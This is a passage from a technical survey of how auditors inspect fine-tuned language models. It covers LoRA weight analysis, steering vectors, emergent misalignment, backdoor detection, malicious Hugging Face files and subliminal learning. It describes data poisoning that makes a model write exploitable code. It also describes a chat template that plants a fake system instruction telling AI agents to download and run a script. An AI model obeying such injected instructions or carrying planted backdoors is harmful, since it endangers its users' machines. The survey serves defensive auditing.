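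When a LoRA adapter is kept in its own file, its owner can detach it to get the base model back exactly, and can keep dated versions of it. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation (2026)* recommends separable modules of behaviour for these reasons. Keeping the adapter separate doesn't make its numbers any easier to understand, though.

Other researchers point out that weights permit kinds of analysis that text does not. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists interpretability research among the benefits of releasing weights, because some of it needs direct access to the parameters. In the power-grid study, open weights let the auditors compare trained and untrained versions of the same network, trace failures to particular input features, and measure whether training had made those failures better or worse. The method in *Steering Language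 Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one small model towards a trait such as sycophancy and another towards the opposite, then subtracts one model's weight changes from the other's to get a direction for the trait. There is preliminary evidence that such directions can reveal a worrying trait during training without anyone having to find an input that brings it out. The effect of a prompt, by contrast, can only be tested by running the model on some input.

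Some audits, however, do not need the weights. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator audited small clinical prediction networks using only queries. It chose a reference case, searched for departures from it, and measured and described them. A few lines of code did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. The auditing model also reported the networks' noise and training artefacts as faithfully as the faults the researchers had planted, so somebody still had to decide which findings mattered.

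A commenter on Biddulph and Carroll's post suggested combining the two approaches by taking a model trained by reinforcement learning and the same model with an optimised prompt, and training a LoRA adapter on the difference between their behaviours. The adapter would hold whatever the prompt did not capture, and researchers could analyse its vectors with interpretability tools. If they found something important, they could describe it in the prompt and repeat the process.

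## How the choice of fine-tuning method changes what can be inspected

Developers usually choose a fine-tuning method for its cost and results, but the choice also affects what an auditor can do later. Full fine-tuning spreads a change over hundreds of directions in each matrix, while LoRA confines it to a few. An auditor can list those few directions and switch them off one at a time, but the evidence is mixed on whether anyone can tell what they do.

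### What LoRA adds that full fine-tuning does not

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the matrices that the two methods produce, including cases where both had reached the same accuracy on a task. They looked at the whole fine-tuned matrix, W + ΔW, instead of at ΔW alone:

1. Apply SVD to the matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
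3. Compare each of them with every output direction of the base matrix, using cosine similarity, and keep the highest value.
4. If even the highest value is below a chosen threshold, count the direction as an "intruder dimension".

Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to directions that the base model already had. Each strong direction in the new matrix closely matched one in the old matrix, with a similar singular value. LoRA produced strong directions with no close match. Although the old directions together span the whole space, a new direction can combine small amounts of all of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector made up equally of every old direction has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each.

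Intruders became rarer at high rank. In versions of Meta's LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics or code, they appeared at ranks up to 256, but a mathematics model with rank 2,048 had none and closely resembled a fully fine-tuned one. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed the scaling constant α at 8, even very high ranks produced intruders, and setting α to twice the rank reduced them. Higher learning rates (larger training steps) produced more intruders. Freezing A and training only B produced far fewer, which suggests that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the gap between strong and weak directions.

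Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, offer a formula for when an intruder appears. Write σ₁(BA) for the largest singular value of BA. The formula predicts an intruder in a matrix when

(α/r)·σ₁(BA) > θ

where the threshold θ depends only on the singular values of the base matrix. Across 18 adapters, the formula located the strength at which the first intruder appeared to within a factor of two on 82% of matrices. That is less impressive than it sounds, because assigning every matrix the median threshold of its adapter did equally well, although finding that median requires running the measurements first. The formula's better result was in separating matrices with intruders from those without, where it averaged an AUROC of 0.89.

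The formula also explains the difference between the two methods. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the change spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions per matrix, and the strongest direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA concentrates a comparable amount of change in at most r directions, so some of them cross the threshold. The base model matters as much as the method. With the same recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, 8–17% in Qwen and Llama, and none in OLMo-2.

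An auditor who has the base model can get ΔW by subtraction without looking for intruders, but intruders can indicate side effects. Shuttleworth and colleagues cut the top intruder in every matrix to 30% of its strength, then measured accuracy on the new task and forgetting, which is the increase in the model's errors on the kind of text it was originally trained on. In a rank-256 mathematics model, forgetting fell by 33.3% and accuracy by only 0.1%, so an auditor who took that model's most conspicuous new directions for its new skill would have been mostly wrong. In the rank-16 version, the same cut reduced accuracy by 15%, so the top intruders did carry part of the skill there. In the code models, the cut reduced accuracy less at rank 16 (1.6%) than at rank 256 (4.3%).

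Finding no intruders is weak evidence that a model is unchanged. Xie and Alanwar added artificial updates, all of equal size, to the same matrices. Concentrated updates in random directions produced intruders in every matrix, while updates aligned with the base model's strongest directions produced none. Some fine-tuning methods also avoid intruders, including the one presented in *VeFA* (2025). That paper's measurements of LoRA show that the number of intruders in a layer does not reliably indicate how much of the update they account for.

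### A rank-1 adapter as a measuring device

At rank 1, the lowest LoRA rank, A is a single row, so A·a is a single number. The adapter multiplies this number by the column B and adds the result to the output, so the number measures how strongly the adapter is acting on each token. The adapter's behavior determines this number up to scale and sign. At higher ranks, an auditor can mix the numbers that pass from A to B in infinitely many ways without changing what the adapter does, as the previous section explained.

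Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used a rank-1 adapter to study how models learn to reason at length. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The adapter changed all seven matrices in each of the 64 layers. It had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model but recovered most of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

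| Test | Base model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 0.233 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.834 | 0.910 | 0.922 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.490 | 0.581 | 0.591 | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so the adapter and full fine-tuning differ by three problems.

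The adapter has 448 components, one for each matrix, each producing one number per token. To label a component, Ward and colleagues gave a language model the 64 passages on which it was most active. The language model wrote an explanation of up to ten words and graded how well the passages fitted it. It judged 22% of the components cleanly interpretable. One was active on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking their work, and another on single-letter variables in mathematics. Ordinary neurons in the base model's feed-forward layers were about as interpretable, so training a rank-1 adapter did not make its components unusually easy to read. But the components were active more often than the neurons on solutions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning.

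Most components responded to a mixture of things. Ward and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on all 448 numbers together, to split the activations into many rarely active features. This produced about 2,000 usable features. The language model classified 62% of them as cleanly interpretable and another 22% as broad but consistent. One feature was for "Hmm", another for the formula for the volume of a sphere, and another for the word "closed" as topologists use it.

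Turning off parts of the adapter showed that its effect came mainly from the feed-forward components. Removing the attention components lowered scores, but the model still beat the base. Removing the feed-forward components lowered them much more and left the model below the base on one of the three tests. The household-game adapter that Swadha and colleagues analyzed also depended mainly on its feed-forward changes. The single components with the largest effects were in the middle and late layers.

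The labels describe the text on which a component is active, but an auditor also needs to know what the component makes the model do. Ward and colleagues found no clear answer to this through steering, which means strengthening a component's direction and watching how the output changes. The effects were noticeable only at more than 50 times the normal strength, when the model mainly tended to backtrack and write "Wait". Ward and colleagues also suspect that automatic labelling often misses a feature's true role. They knew from the start that the adapter was about reasoning, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have to pick the suspicious labels out of 2,000.

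### Adapters that add the same vector every time

Some adapters add nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text is about. Researchers call a fixed vector added this way a steering vector.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA-trained models that apply what they learned far beyond their training examples. They found that in many cases the adapter acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations. It pushes the model towards a general concept, which helps on the training task and also affects the model's behaviour wherever the concept is relevant. Steering vectors trained from scratch, without LoRA, had the same effect.

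The finding held even for a backdoor task. Adding the same vector to every input was enough, although one would expect the adapter to act only when the trigger is present. Presumably the base model's own processing makes the behavior depend on the trigger. For an auditor, the whole change may be a single direction that is easy to extract, but studying it may not help find the trigger, because the direction is the same whether or not the trigger is present.

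*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes one way to extract the vector, which is to run the model with and without the adapter, subtract the activations, and find the main direction of the differences. An auditor can then add that direction to the unmodified base model and see how much of the behaviour returns. The method requires only the adapter, the base model and some text.

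A developer can also train steering vectors instead of an adapter. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), training steering vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improved models nearly as much as full fine-tuning did, and LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. An auditor has half as much to interpret in a steering vector, because it has an output direction but no input direction. The paper's working assumption is that steering vectors can only amplify features the model already has. If so, what they can add is limited, but a base model trained on the internet already has features for many kinds of bad behaviour.

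### Emergent misalignment from rank-1 adapters

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data starts to behave harmfully in general. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code also became hostile or harmful in conversations unrelated to code. In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, and reported that the model changed abruptly during training, when the adapter's weights suddenly changed direction. Soligo and colleagues reported that year that models fine-tuned on different harmful data converged on similar internal directions. Both results are encouraging for auditors hoping to find a standard sign of misalignment in the weights.

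Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-1 experiment in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and regularly sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. A judge model scored the answers, and coherent answers that were badly at odds with human values counted as misaligned. Misalignment rose sharply soon after training began, so the experiment reproduced the behavioural result.

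To detect a turn in the weights, Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's position at each training step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. They computed the cosine similarity between (earlier − *v*) and (later − *v*), where *v* is the adapter's vector at the current step. The score is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. They saw one spike, around step 200 in the first round of training, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. Later rounds showed only irregular waves, whether the model was getting better or worse. The spike came from a rank-1 adapter, but the behavioural scores they compare it with come from a rank-32 adapter, which weakens this part of the test. An auditor who receives only a finished adapter could not run this test, because it requires copies saved throughout training.

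Rao and colleagues also found that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign the model, but that retraining it on bad advice could misalign it again. The repair had at first appeared to withstand this retraining, when the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. It failed once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, a weakness that a short test after the repair could easily have missed.

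The 2025 post *emergent misalignment on a budget* describes producing emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with LoRA on a single layer. Steering vectors taken from these adapters reproduced only part of the behaviour in the original model, so not every small adapter can be fully described as adding a constant vector.

### Adapters with a few dozen bytes

An adapter can be smaller than LoRA at rank 1, its lowest rank. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B trains about 2.5 million parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. A variant called LoRA-XS trains only 196 at rank 1, one for each adapted matrix. TinyLoRA, which Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), can train as few as one parameter for the whole model.

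TinyLoRA saves parameters by not learning any directions. It computes

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V hold the strongest singular directions and singular values of the base matrix itself, and the P's are small random matrices that never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices can share.

Training 13 such numbers, stored in 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Part of this gain probably came from the model getting used to the test's format, since in a second set of experiments it scored 88.2% before fine-tuning and 91.8% with 13 numbers. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 numbers and 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 for fine-tuning all 7.6 billion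 weights.

These results required reinforcement learning. Training on worked solutions instead gave 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on worked solutions has to fit every word, including details that don't matter. In reinforcement learning, the only useful new information is the reward, which is at most one bit per attempt when answers are marked right or wrong. That may be little enough to fit into a very small adapter. All the results are for mathematics, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to match them.

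TinyLoRA is in some ways harder to inspect than a rank-1 LoRA with millions of parameters, even though it trains only 13. A rank-1 LoRA learns its directions from the task, so they can provide clues about it. TinyLoRA takes its directions from the base model, so an SVD of its weight difference yields only combinations of those directions. The 13 numbers set the strengths of random mixtures of these directions, and an auditor can't interpret them without the random matrices P that define the mixtures. The intruder test also can't flag such an adapter at the threshold Xie and Alanwar used, which counts a direction as an intruder only if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below 0.5. Morris and colleagues used two of the base model's directions per matrix, so every changed direction lies in the plane of those two and has a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 with one of them.

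### Why a small file can make a large change

The size of an adapter file shows how many parameters the trainer could choose, but not how strongly they affect the model. Rao and colleagues set α to 256 for their rank-1 adapter, which multiplies BA by 256 without adding parameters to the file. In TinyLoRA, one shared parameter changes many weight matrices at once and affects every token of every answer.

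The effect of fine-tuning also depends heavily on the base model. Morris and colleagues suspect that their models already had the knowledge to solve the problems and had to change only their style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. This fits the finding that Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Llama, since other researchers suspect that Qwen had already been trained on similar problems. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable result for harmful behaviour. Activations recorded on the evaluation questions alone, before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned the answers would be after it. The outcome therefore depended partly on the base model, and inspecting the adapter alone could not fully explain it.

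File size limits how much new information an adapter can hold. Twenty-six bytes cannot store a customer database, or even a long sentence to which the base model assigns low probability, but they can be enough to select a behaviour that the base model already has. An auditor can use file size to rule out large-scale memorisation, but not a backdoor or a change of character. For example, an adapter that makes a model flatter its users could have a file the same size as that of the 120-number mathematics adapter.

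### Feature dictionaries trained on the base model

If small adapters mostly redirect what a base model already has, tools built for the base model ought to work on its fine-tuned versions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the obvious candidates, because training one is expensive and researchers have already published sets for some popular models. Each SAE has a dictionary that lists a direction in the activations for each feature. An auditor could pass the fine-tuned model's activations through the SAE and see which features have changed.

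Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, reports that sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries trained on the base model miss much of what LoRA adds. He trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Google's Gemma-2-9B on general instructions, and subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's at six layers. He tried to rebuild these differences from Gemma Scope, a published set of dictionaries for the base model with 16,384 features per layer. The relative error was between 1.13 and 2.46, which is worse than the error of 1 from rebuilding every difference as zero. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors between 0.34 and 0.65 on fresh text.

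This is weak evidence that LoRA creates new features. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained to reconstruct complete activations, not differences between them. They might fail just as badly on the difference between two ordinary activations of the base model, which the study did not test. The adapters also hardly changed the model, whose replies to test prompts were identical to the base model's. Each adapter was trained only once.

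The study's other main result is that the closest match between a new feature and any Gemma Scope feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.071. The closest of 16,384 random vectors in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.067, so the new features were almost exactly as unlike the old ones as random directions are. Prasanth K instead compares the result with zero, which is the expected value for a single random pair. The low similarity could mean that LoRA adds something new, but it could also mean that many features in the new dictionaries had barely moved from their random starting values.

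A base-model dictionary can still be useful when fine-tuning strengthens something the dictionary already has a feature for. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which SAEs uncovered a "toxic persona" feature that strongly predicted emergent misalignment. But even if a base-model dictionary shows no change, the adapter may still have made one. An auditor can check by measuring how much of the activation difference the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If most of it is missing, it is better to train a new dictionary on the adapter's own activity, as Ward and colleagues did, although that dictionary can only learn features that appear in the text the auditor supplies.

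### Training a fresh adapter to probe a suspect model

LoRA can also help to inspect a model that somebody else trained by any method. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, start from the idea that a model needs only a small adjustment to do something it has already learned. An auditor can therefore train a new adapter towards a suspected behaviour and measure how much the weights have to change. The approach needs neither the original adapter nor a clean base model. (Arazzi and Nocera call their tool LoRAcle, but it is unrelated to the LoRAcles of the previous section.)

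They tested it on image classifiers with backdoors. Suppose that a classifier recognises ten kinds of object, but an attacker has trained it to answer "truck" whenever a small patch appears in the corner of the picture. The auditor has some clean pictures and doesn't know about the patch or the truck. For each of the ten classes, the auditor trains a small adapter towards that class and takes two measurements of its weight difference:

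- the relative size of the change, E = ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix;
- the alignment C, which is the cosine similarity between ΔW and the suspect model's own weights W.

The auditor then standardises both measurements across the classes and subtracts the first from the second. The class with the highest result is the likely target, because the model needed only a small adjustment in a direction its weights already favoured. For "truck", the attacker's shortcut already provides part of that adjustment. Arazzi and Nocera repeat the procedure with pictures generated from the model, and treat agreement between the two versions as a reason for confidence in the result.

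When the attacker had altered 20% of the training pictures, the method ranked the true target first for 86.7% of models, compared with 80.0% for the best of three rival methods. Using size alone gave 73.3% and alignment alone 67.2%, so combining them helped. The method depends on a difference between familiar and unfamiliar content. In a separate control, an untrained network did not show this difference, which suggests that the measurements reflect what a model has learned.

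The method did much worse on subtle attacks. With 1% of the pictures altered, it found the target class for 42% of models, even though it could select about three of the ten classes. Picking three classes at random would succeed about 30% of the time. The method would therefore miss most attacks that need only a few poisoned examples.

Higher ranks gave better detection here, unlike in Ward and colleagues' work, where a low rank made the adapter easier to study. On one set of models, the success rate rose from 48% at rank 1 to 96% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 64, and stayed at 100% when the probe was a full-rank matrix. A low rank reduces the compute the probe needs, but the signal doesn't come from it.

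The method has not been shown to work on language models, and it would be harder to apply to them because a language model could have any hidden behaviour, whereas an image classifier has a fixed list of possible targets. An auditor would have to list suspected behaviours, collect examples of each, train a probe for each and compare the results. This might help to choose among ten suspicions from another tool, but it would not help with a behaviour that nobody had thought of.

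### What each choice means for an auditor

The table below assumes the auditor has the base model. The entry for soft prompts is based on the experiments by Lester and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues described in earlier sections.

| Developer's choice | What becomes easier to inspect | What remains or becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Few intruder dimensions, so the base model's main directions stay recognisable | The change is spread over hundreds of directions per matrix |
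| LoRA, high rank | The change is in a separate file that the auditor can remove | Many directions to explain, and the strongest may be side effects |
| LoRA, low rank | Few directions, which the auditor can test one by one | Intruder dimensions are common, and the directions can still mix several functions |
| Rank-1 LoRA | One number per matrix and token, with no ambiguity except scale and sign | Only 22% of components had a clean label in Ward and colleagues' test, and their effects were unclear |
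| Bias or steering vectors | The same addition for every input, with no input direction to decipher | The condition that triggers a behaviour may lie in the base model |
| Soft prompts | All weights stay unchanged, and the trained vectors sit in one place | The nearest words usually mean little, and there is no weight difference to analyse |

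## Establishing where an adapter came from and what it modifies

Most of the methods described so far require the adapter's exact base model, and someone who has downloaded an adapter may not know which model that is. The download may also contain more than weights. An auditor therefore checks the file first, then works out what it modifies, then asks the publisher for records and training data.

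### Checking the file for hidden programs

Some model downloads include scripts. In May 2026, somebody copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal data in text, and told users to start the model with a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a count the attackers probably inflated. Reading the script would have exposed the attack, but software that loads models can also run code the user never agreed to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in a popular library for image generators. The library's safety check and loader looked for custom code in different ways, so a repository with a file named None.py could pass the check and still have its code run.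 Hugging Face released a fix in May 2026.

Attackers can also hide malware in the model file itself. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five came from two accounts and were in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers.

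One account, Mir2k, had attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of two model files. Software that loads GGUF reads only the parts listed at the start of the file, so the extra program caused no error or warning. The loader for Safetensors, another common format, rejects files with leftover bytes. On the day of the scan, Mir2k also changed both models' chat templates, which are short programs that arrange a conversation into the text the model reads. The new templates included an instruction to begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the hidden program.

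The other account, timdedid, used only the template. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

The timdedid attack has a trigger and a hidden behaviour, like a backdoor, but both are in the chat template as readable text. Düzgün's scanning tool can remove such a template and rebuild the file without changing the weights. Models in other formats also come with chat templates, so an auditor should read those too. A publisher can replace a harmless template later, as Mir2k did, so the auditor should also record the audited files' hash, a short code that changes if any byte changes.

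A clean scan doesn't show what the weights make the model do. The scanner looks for programs and suspicious instructions, but a trained backdoor consists of ordinary numbers stored where the format expects them. In an experiment reported by Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open model with ten poisoned examples. The model then reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The dangerous code doesn't exist until the model writes it, so a file scanner can't find it. The November result therefore doesn't show that the models in the other 3,273,384 repositories behave safely.

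### Finding the base model

An adapter's configuration file normally names its base model, and the shapes of B and A rule out any base whose matrices have incompatible dimensions. A merged model lacks both clues, and although its Hugging Face page may name a parent, the site does not verify this field. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the site's models documented no parent.

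The modelDNA tool compares weights to find a model's parent. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays close to its base, while separately trained models have almost nothing in common entry by entry. The tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each matrix, always at the same positions, and computes their cosine similarity with the numbers at those positions in each candidate parent. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes.

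The tool also compares how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, the small vectors of biases and scaling constants, and the largest singular values. It combines all four comparisons into a probability and reports a parent only at 0.90 or above. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models with documented parents and eight candidate bases. It identified the right parent every time and made no false match in 107 wrong pairings. True parents scored at least 0.94 and wrong ones at most 0.66, a clear separation, though the sample was small. The tool found no match for a further model, whose makers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48.

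Closely related bases can tie, as Mistral 7B versions 0.1 and 0.3 sometimes do. Either answer may be enough to settle a dispute about copying, but an auditor who wants ΔW needs the exact version, because subtracting the wrong one leaves the difference between the two bases in the result. The auditor can check a candidate base by subtracting its weights from the matrices the trainer didn't adapt. With the right base at the same precision, the result should be exactly zero.

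A dishonest publisher can disguise the parent model by reordering a feed-forward layer's inner values, the harmless swap described earlier, which ruins any comparison by position. The reordering leaves singular values unchanged, so modelDNA treats low direct similarity combined with matching singular values as a warning sign. Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that the tool still works if someone retrains the model heavily.

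Other researchers have also found traces of a model's ancestry in its weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, remove the structure that all networks of a given design share and compare what remains. On small networks and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, their score perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, even after LoRA merging, pruning (deleting weights) or rounding. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models with the same base by the amount of data and the kind of training used afterward.

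An auditor without the weights has to use a model's outputs. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probabilities that models assign to texts. A model fits its fine-tuning examples unusually well, and models later derived from it keep some of that fit. The method can recover which models descended from which, but it doesn't give the auditor the weight change ΔW.

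### Merged, rounded and stacked changes

A ΔW recovered by subtraction contains small rounding errors, which grow when the merged model is quantized, or stored at lower precision. A typical 4-bit format stores each weight as a small integer, to be multiplied by a scale shared by a block of weights.

Suppose the neighbouring values that a block can store are 0.01 apart. A weight of 0.021 rounds to 0.02. If the adapter adds 0.001, the weight becomes 0.022 and still rounds to 0.02, so the change disappears. A weight of 0.0245 also rounds to 0.02, but adding 0.001 makes it 0.0255, which rounds to 0.03, so the change looks ten times as large as it was.

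Rounding weights to four bits can change them more than fine-tuning does. For two sets of weights with equal norm, a cosine similarity of c corresponds to a relative distance of √(2 − 2c). The 4-bit copy of Mistral had a similarity of 0.998 to its original, so it was about 6.3% away. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 that Bin Adil and Aamir also measured, had a similarity of 0.9998 to its base, or a distance of 2%. At four bits, their tool can still identify the parent model but cannot distinguish a light fine-tune from a rounded copy.

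The adapter's main directions may still be detectable, because rounding errors spread over thousands of directions. If the errors behave like random noise, their largest singular value in a 4096 by 4096 matrix is about 2/√4096, or 1/32, of their total size. For the Mistral copy, that is 0.2% of the size of the weights. A rank-16 adapter with a total size of 2% of the weights and equal singular values would have 0.5% in each direction, so all 16 would stand out. Any direction weaker than about 0.2% would be hidden by the noise, even if it produced the behaviour the auditor was looking for.

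Suppose fine-tuning is stacked: a company fine-tunes a public model to follow instructions, and a customer then merges in a LoRA adapter. Subtracting the public model's weights from the final model's gives only the sum of both changes, as with AuditBench's combined adapters. If the company's intermediate model is available, the auditor should subtract its weights instead to isolate the adapter's change.

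Some publishers also blend several fine-tuned models into one, usually by taking a weighted average of their weights. If x₀, x₁ and x₂ are the parents' weights and y is the blend, then

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀)

Here β₁ and β₂ are the shares of the second and third parents, and the first parent has the rest. The subtraction matters because the parents are nearly identical, while their differences usually point in quite different directions. Ordinary least squares then recovers the shares from the same sampled numbers that modelDNA uses to find a parent. For one published blend of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the auditor has to supply the list of possible parents. In one test, the true parent was missing from the list, and the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

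### Signatures and component lists

The auditor should ask the publisher for the base model's exact version, the rank and scaling constant, the list of adapted matrices, the training data, and any system prompt used in training. The answers are only claims unless something, such as a signed record, connects them to the file.

To sign a model, a publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can then confirm that the files haven't changed since the key holder signed them. The signature doesn't show how the key holder trained the model or what the model does, and an attacker can also produce a valid signature for a backdoored adapter.

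Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that many users never run the files the developer signed. The developer signs the full-precision weights, and somebody else, usually a volunteer or another company, publishes the rounded version that people download. Even if that publisher signs too, the two valid signatures don't prove that one file came from the other.

An auditor can get that proof by repeating the rounding on the signed original and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories, of which 198 were suitable, and none recorded everything needed for this check. The exact bytes depend on compiler and processor settings, and GGUF has no field for these. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, however, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC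 processors.

An exact match shows that whoever rounded the weights did so honestly, but if the original contained a backdoor, the rounded version may still have it. The same kind of check should work for a merged adapter. An auditor with the base model, the adapter and the scaling constant can repeat the merge and compare the results.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into the files that a signature covers. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes recording dataset identifiers, processing steps, model hashes and configuration. The list normally refers to the data without including it, because the data may be private. Publishers who write the list by hand can leave things out. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a training platform that generates and signs the list itself and links the hashes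 of everything involved, so the auditor has to trust the platform instead of the trainer.

With such a record, an auditor who receives a dataset can confirm that it is the one the platform used, but cannot tell from the record whether the dataset is harmless. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating signed provenance or a component list as automatic proof that a system is safe.

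### Reading the training data

Reading the training data is worthwhile whenever the publisher provides it. A programmer reading a few hundred examples would have a fair chance of noticing ten with the same security flaw. But data can also change a model in ways no reader could predict from the examples.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

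1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter in Cloud and colleagues' experiments removed 23–38% of the replies and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, with LoRA at rank 8, it appeared for only some animals. When the training data were numbers, the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model or behave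 very similarly.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After rank-32 training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. An auditor who tests the model without its training prompt could easily miss the change.

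They also found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning, and they concluded that LoRA causes it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected the finding about rank. A lower rank needs a higher learning rate, and when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. With about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

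LoRA isn't essential, however. Feng and colleagues got the same effect in high-rank adapters by penalising large weight changes, and in full fine-tuning by using far more data. They suggest that anything that pushes training towards simpler solutions strengthens the hidden preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that, in a Qwen model that handles text and images, the effect on the probability of the trait's answers was almost as strong at rank 256 as at rank 8. A low-rank adapter may be easier for an auditor to analyse, but it is also more likely to have learned something that its data doesn't show.

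The effect occurs with ordinary sentences as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports a similar test using a teacher's paraphrases, from which filters had removed any sign of the preference. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not measurably.

A trait can also pass through several models in turn. Vo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for owls and trained a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of the base model that learned only from numbers the previous model generated. The first-generation students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth-generation students in 21.1%, while the original model mentioned none in 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, two of which they picked because the teachers produced a lot of usable data. When they removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation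 students stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted towards the preference.

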